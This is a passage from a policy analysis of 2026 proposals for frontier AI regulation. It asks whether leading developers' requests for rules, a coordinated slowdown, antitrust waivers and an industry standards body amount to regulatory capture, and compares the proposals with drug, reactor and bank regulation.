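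Spending on lobbyists is harder to interpret. Meta spent $24.4 million on federal lobbying in 2024, about ten times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but disclosure forms do not show how much of that concerned AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI involving senior European Commission officials in 2023, 84 of which included industry representatives. Industry had access, but the EU still adopted rules for general-purpose models.

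Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules or rules with the wrong priorities. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. These are only the experts' opinions, but they differ from the usual accusation that the leading developers want heavy regulation.

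### The requests of 2026

Anthropic asked for much stricter rules in June 2026. Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory testing and the power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. He wrote that the risks had been too unclear in 2023 and 2024 to justify more than transparency rules, although he had asked the Senate for mandatory tests in 2023.

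Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was by then winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has more to gain from rules that slow everyone down. But Amodei had asked for tests before release when Anthropic was a small challenger, so its later success cannot be the only reason for such requests. In between, Anthropic accepted much weaker laws while stronger ones seemed politically impossible.

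Developers also disagreed about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 most of the biggest AI companies signed a letter from Nvidia's chief executive supporting such models, but Anthropic did not, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026). Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free alternatives threaten its business. Safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models. Several of Anthropic's main rivals supported the letter, so the leading developers were not united against this kind of competition.

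In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. The limits on self-improvement would probably bind the most advanced developers first, but they would also make it harder for a company that was behind to overtake those developers quickly.

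### Asking for permission to slow down

Amodei had first proposed a slowdown on September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Part of his plan was for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The phrase can mean that no company would lose its position by being careful, a risk that is a real obstacle to slowing down alone. It can also describe an arrangement that keeps the leading companies ahead of their competitors.

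Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

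Good intentions might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Sharing a method for testing models would probably carry little legal risk, but agreeing to release them more slowly is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

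Suppose two rivals each spend $3 billion on a new model every six months. If they agree to wait nine months between models, each saves $2 billion a year, and their customers pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other. The agreement could be profitable even if it made no one safer. Amodei says the extra time is for safety work, and a regulator could check whether the companies spent the savings on it.

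Four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18. Huamani reported that they allege the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal on the day he published it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and called for governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country.

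The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, because companies may legally follow a rival's example if each decides independently. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The law treats those requests differently from a private deal. In Pennington, a case about coal miners' wages, the Supreme Court also held that competitors may jointly lobby officials even if they intend to eliminate competition. Developers that wanted to hold back their rivals would therefore be much safer asking for a law than agreeing on a release schedule.

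### A standards body of their own

In July 2026 Hassabis called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the talks had begun before Amodei's essay.

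Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. By late September the companies planned to set up a standards body without the government and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody had announced what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

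The planned AI body is modeled on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency has to approve most of its rules. Neither would be true of the AI body. Without compulsory membership, it could not impose costs on a newcomer that ignored it. That could change if large customers or insurers demanded certification, or if Congress later adopted its standards.

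The power to certify auditors could matter most. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer, compared the leading laboratories' plans to credit rating. In 1975 the US securities regulator gave three rating agencies an official status without publishing how others could earn it. By his account, there were still only three such agencies 25 years later, and the companies whose bonds they rated paid their fees. The agencies then gave their top rating to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis.

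Gomez, who competes with the leading laboratories, called them a "cartel". He has his own reasons to object, but the danger is real. A certifier that approves only a few auditors can make audits expensive for everyone, and a certifier funded by the leading laboratories may be reluctant to fail them. Published criteria and appeals to an outside body would reduce both problems.

A second voluntary arrangement included more companies. On September 29, Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord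 legal force. If it did, a voluntary standard that some companies had helped to shape would apply to rivals that had no part in shaping it.

### The accusation of capture

Critics on the right say that safety rules are a barrier to entry. In October 2025 Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes how regulatory capture could happen without anyone lying. Legislators know little about AI, so they ask the leading developers for advice, and the result is "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats".

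Critics on the left accuse the companies of trying to escape the law. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, wrote in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies wanted immunity from antitrust law, their own regulator and an end to state rules. She argued that a new regulator is far easier to control than existing law, which state officials and private citizens can also enforce. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug companies to reveal risks that regulators had missed. She thinks the threat of similar suits would make investors avoid dangerous AI products.

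In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is wrong to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Teachout's list combines requests from companies that disagreed. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state laws, and OpenAI said it did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Her argument doesn't depend on the companies agreeing, because the public could lose most of its existing protection if each company gets the exemption it cares about most.

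Amodei answered Sacks the same month by pointing to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so hurting them would make no sense. That reasoning applies to start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, but not to those that build competing models.

Anthropic also told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI noted that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence of sincerity than a speech because the company has to give something up. But it could also reassure investors before a share sale, which the article suggests as a motive for the warnings.

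According to Huamani, Trump asked why industry leaders would want rules that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". They might have expected the rules to hurt their rivals more, or they might have thought the danger from AI was real. Public support for a rule is consistent with either motive.

### Which requests are most revealing

The details of companies' requests are better evidence. Anthropic proposed a power to reverse releases that would apply to its own models after they went on sale, whereas Philip Morris supported a law that exempted its existing cigarettes from approval. But Anthropic's attempt to remove the public pricing requirement from SB 1047 did nothing for safety and may have protected its commercial terms. OpenAI's request to count the EU code as compliance is harder to judge, because avoiding duplicate rules can be good policy even when it mainly helps large companies.

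Sacks's claim that Anthropic wrote the draft bill with a threshold of 10^25 would be more damaging if emails showed that the company chose that number to cover smaller rivals. A lower threshold could also reflect concern that better algorithms were making smaller models dangerous. Earlier drafts and the company's reasons for rejecting 10^26 would help distinguish between these motives.

Up to 2025, the leading developers mostly tried to weaken or avoid binding rules, which is strong evidence against a shared plan to regulate their rivals out of the market. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic, which supported more regulation than the others and later asked for a power to block releases. The public has no internal documents about AI rules like those that revealed Philip Morris's plans. If the subscribers' lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss, their lawyers will be able to demand the companies'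 private messages about the slowdown.

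## Where the three precedents match AI compute and where they do not

The heads of the leading AI companies disagree about which existing regulator to copy. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Hassabis wants a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and Altman wants an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Whether any of these would protect the companies from competition depends on details, and the three precedents of drugs, reactors and banks differ from one another in those details as much as they differ from AI.

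| Feature | Drugs | Reactors | Banks | AI above a compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost beside the cost of entering anyway | Large, mostly trials | Large for a designer, small beside building a plant | Small at the size thresholds, heavier for the smallest banks | Small for reports and audits, uncertain for approval |
| What the duty attaches to | Each drug | Each design and each plant | The firm | The firm for audits, each model for reports or approval |
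| Delay against product life | Years of trials, then about ten months of review, for a decade or more of sales | One to four years of review for 40 years or more of operation | Little for existing banks | A month to three months in most proposals, for perhaps a year of sales |
| Exemptions for small firms | Fee waivers | None by firm size, though advanced reactors pay lower fees | Many duties | Most duties |
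| Substitutes for buyers | Few for some diseases | Power from gas, coal and other sources | Other banks and lenders | Foreign and open-weight models |
| Selling unfinished work to an approved firm | Common | Possible, but to few buyers | Owners can sell the whole bank | Easier for ideas and staff than for models |
| Effect of one approval on the next | Cheaper for copies, not for new drugs | Cheaper for the same design | Little | Developers could reuse tests, but not results |

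### Reports and audits

A drug company spends much of its money on evidence for the FDA, while an AI developer spends most of its money on training, which no rule requires. Suppose trials make up two-thirds of the cost of a drug, and the company would run none of them without the FDA. The approval requirement then triples the cost of entry. By the square-root rule from the economic models, the number of firms plus one would fall by 42%. The earlier guess was that audits would add 3% to the costs of the smallest AI developer in the FRONTIER Act's large tier, which would reduce the number of firms plus one by about 1.5%.

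That guess could be badly wrong, as the official forecast for audits after Enron was. If the audits actually cost ten times as much, they would add 30% to that developer's costs and reduce the number of firms plus one by about 12%, still far less than in the drug example. An error that large seems unlikely for these audits, because the auditor only has to check whether a company followed its own framework.

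An annual audit covers a whole company, so a developer that releases 20 models a year may pay little more than one that releases a single model. A drug company, by contrast, must run separate trials for each drug. A rule that required approval for each AI model would therefore remove one advantage of size, but it would add the risk of refusal, which a company with other products can survive more easily.

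### Approval before release

As a share of the product's life, the proposed AI reviews could be about as long as NuScale's reactor review. Trump's June 2026 order set up vetting for up to a month before release, according to Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed reviews of up to 30 days, voluntary at first and later a condition of selling frontier models in the United States. If a model is worth selling for a year, 30 days is 8% of that time. NuScale's 42-month review was about 9% of the 40 years for which the NRC first licenses a reactor.

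Developers also keep changing their models after release, whereas an approved drug stays the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that one-off certification fails for systems that change between measurements. If every monthly update needed a 30-day review, a developer would always have a version waiting for approval. The FDA has faced this problem with AI medical devices and now lets manufacturers get some planned changes approved in advance.

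Those devices also provide some direct evidence of how an approval agency treats AI products. An opinion piece, RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026), cites a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States. The United States authorised DermaSensor, a skin-cancer detector, three years after Europe and Australia did. Some of the gap may come from companies that never applied to the FDA. Medical devices may also need evidence from patients, while testers can put thousands of questions to a general AI model in a day.

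Waiting to release a model harms an AI developer less in one respect, because it can use the model itself in the meantime, for instance to write code for the next one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving models before training and again before release, lists unauthorised internal use among the ways a company could evade the rules. A leading developer would probably gain more from internal use than a start-up would, because it has more chips to run the model on. Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) describes proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a developer could use a model in its own research. Such a rule would remove this advantage, but Lorica doubts that public use would reveal the dangers of giving a model access to a laboratory's research tools.

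A regulator could also decide whether to grant a licence before a model is trained. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for licensing, distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. A development licence could keep a company from spending $139 million on a model it isn't allowed to sell, much as the NRC's combined licence reduces the risk that a company finishes a reactor it isn't allowed to run. But with no model to test, the regulator would have to judge the company by its plans and its record, and a newcomer has no record.

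### Banks as a guide to thresholds

Banks are the best evidence of how firms behave near a threshold. Some stop growing just below it, and others merge to get well past it. Frontier AI developers have less room to wait, because one that paused below a threshold would quickly fall behind. A bank growing by 5% a year takes about two years to grow by 10%. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year, which is about 10% every 25 days. A company that isn't competing at the frontier could stay below a threshold for years.

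The case for exempting small firms is weaker in AI than in banking. Bank thresholds exempt small banks mainly because they hold few deposits, so their failure does limited damage. AI thresholds exempt small developers partly because they have little money, but the damage a model can do doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. If someone steals or publishes the model's weights, anyone with suitable chips can run it.

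### Substitutes and ways around approval

Reactor owners could not pass the full cost of regulation on to customers when gas plants sold the same electricity for less. Foreign models could limit AI prices in the same way. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). If American rules made American models more expensive, some customers would switch to foreign ones, and the leading American developers might gain nothing from having fewer domestic rivals.

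This argument holds only if the rule doesn't cover foreign models. Hassabis's proposed framework could cover frontier models from any country, including open-weight ones. That would be closer to drug approval, which keeps out medicines that only foreign regulators have approved. It could benefit the leading companies greatly if foreign developers failed the tests or refused to take them. But there is also a legitimate safety reason to cover foreign models, since they can be just as dangerous as domestic ones, so the rule's scope would not be good evidence of capture.

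A voluntary test might have a similar effect. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks and other regulated companies could treat the government's review as a seal of inspection. If a foreign laboratory gives a model away, there may be nobody willing to take it through the review, and the model would then lose some of the highest-paying customers.

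Drug start-ups can also get around approval by selling the rights to a drug before the expensive trials begin. In AI the expensive step is training, which comes before the review, so a start-up has little to sell halfway through development except its ideas and staff. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of the start-up Inflection and paid to license its models, and Google made a similar deal with Character.AI. Such deals give investors a reason to back newcomers, but they may also remove future rivals.

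Start-ups that build products on someone else's model face fewer obstacles. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the FDA is considering a programme in which developers of general models would file confidential information that medical-device companies could refer to in their own applications. Each device company would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective. The programme would make it easier for companies to sell AI products, but it would not help them compete with the developers whose models they use.

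Generic drugs and repeat reactors are cheaper to approve because they are copies of products already approved. A new AI model is not a copy, so its developer can reuse earlier tests but not their results. *Certified Safe* predicts that a regulator will accumulate private knowledge of past experiments and each company's reliability. That should speed up reviews, but mostly for companies the regulator already knows, as happened at the FDA. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a proposal to write this advantage into the rules. Companies with at least one earlier clearance for certain kinds of radiology software could skip some later reviews, while a newcomer would first have to go through the ordinary process.

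### Chips and capital

Frontier AI might have few competitors even without regulation. *Certified Safe* expected a single training run to cost as much as $1 billion by 2027 and concluded that the industry could not support many firms. It described this as an advantage because a regulator would have fewer companies to watch. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei has also said AI's need for compute tends to concentrate economic power. A few million dollars in compliance costs is unlikely to decide who enters the industry when training costs so much more.

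In the economic models, however, losing a firm raises the others' profits most when the market has few firms. Investors can fund chips, but they can't remove the risk that a regulator will refuse a finished model. Moonshot's success suggests that chips are a weaker barrier than they seem, since American export controls were supposed to keep the best ones out of China. This evidence is not conclusive, because Kahn also reported suspicions that Moonshot had obtained restricted chips or trained its model on the outputs of American models.

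### "An FDA for AI" and other analogies

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said companies should release future models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The technology industry and others in the White House objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and the order Trump signed in June was much milder. Tech Policy Press argued that the FDA comparison had collapsed when Trump, worried about slowing innovation, cancelled an earlier draft an hour before he was due to sign it. Even that draft would have made participation voluntary for developers.

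The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that generally opposes regulation, made the opposite complaint. It argued that the June order had in practice created something like an FDA, because companies were delaying releases without anyone knowing what would make a model safe enough. Both descriptions are partly right. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Informal regulation could be harder on newcomers than formal rules, because newcomers can read published standards but may not know which officials to contact. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favors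 independent standards and audits over a regulator that the White House controls.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argues that requiring approval held back promising medicines and would hold back AI too. The drug evidence supports the first claim. The second is less certain, because much of the cost of drug approval comes from proving that a drug works, and an AI customer can often find out in an afternoon whether a model works. Most AI proposals would require testing only for danger, which makes them more like the FDA's rules before 1962. Those rules were strict enough to stop thalidomide, and more than twice as many firms introduced new drugs under them as did a decade later.

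Amodei compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, but also complains that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulation. His proposed AI tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Testing for these is a narrower job than judging a drug, though it may not be quick. *Certified Safe* notes that the FAA has thousands of specific conditions for large airliners and doubts that anyone can yet write a reliable list for AI.

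Nuclear comparisons are more common in academic work. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, including some about domestic safety rules. Critics object that AI is software, that it has many uses, and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, because we also learn from seeing why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair defence, but the lessons Hatz collects from domestic regulation concern risk management, oversight, liability and accidents, not who could afford to comply. For competition, the biggest difference is probably that people can copy a model, unlike a reactor, and send it abroad in an afternoon.

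FINRA is an awkward model for a different reason. Kahn reported that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay its fines than to comply. A fine that large firms can ignore but small ones can't also puts small firms at a disadvantage. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed as well as standards that the industry wrote.

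Kahn preferred to compare AI with restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they must follow many rules, so he is right that regulated markets can be competitive. But losing one frontier developer could affect prices, while losing one restaurant among thousands would have little effect.

### Which remedies would carry over

Waiving a regulator's fees would do little for AI start-ups, because the fees would be small compared with the cost of training. Paying for their audits and tests would help more. Neither measure needs to reduce safety, as long as the reviews stay the same and taxpayers cover the cost. If the largest developers pay instead, the regulator will depend on their money. Just over half of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024 came from industry fees, and *Certified Safe* warns that an AI regulator with similar funding could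 be open to capture.

Size tiers would save small developers more money but reduce safety more. Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These rules would not apply to a company with $20 million that builds a specialised model that can help design a dangerous virus. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

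Hassabis would use capability from the start, covering any model that scored high enough on a set of benchmarks. A small company with a leading model would then face the same review as Google, while a specialised biology model might still not be covered if the benchmarks measured general ability. Transformer warned that running full safety tests on every model would put many start-ups out of business. A compromise would be to give more models a short, publicly funded test and investigate only those with worrying results. Size could still determine who needs annual audits. The delays would strain some small companies, but exempting them would mean accepting the risk that their models are dangerous.

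Shared testing would lower costs for everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that AI companies pay for common testing tools that any evaluator can use, while money from outside the industry pays for the standards. A newcomer would not have to build its own tests, just as a generic drug company does not repeat the original trials. Shared testing could also reduce safety, because a flaw in the tests would affect every model at once, and developers could train their models to pass the tests. For this reason, Hassabis wants the standards body eventually to write its own secret tests. *Certified Safe* suggests that a regulator could get automated tests from "more trusted developers", but those would probably be incumbents, whose tests might suit their own models best.

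Deadlines for regulators would answer David Sacks's objection that an AI agency would create "long queues" of models waiting for approval. As with the proposed CAISI tests, a deadline gives up some safety if the developer can release the model when time runs out, and it achieves little if the developer must keep waiting. Regulators could limit the loss of safety by letting the developer offer the model through its own servers, where it can withdraw the model later, but not publish the weights until testing is complete. That would put developers of open-weight models at a disadvantage, and some of them are the leaders' main challengers.

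An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a rule that may have outlived its purpose. The American law that lets the FDA charge drug companies fees lasts five years at a time, and the agency negotiates each renewal with the industry before Congress votes. Expiry dates therefore give established companies regular chances to bargain, while companies that don't exist yet can't take part. If Congress fails to agree, a safety protection could lapse just as models become more capable. Letting only the compute threshold expire would be safer, as long as the old number stayed in force until officials chose a new one. Approvals for individual models could expire too, which would force developers to retest old models against new dangers. But an expired approval wouldn't affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.
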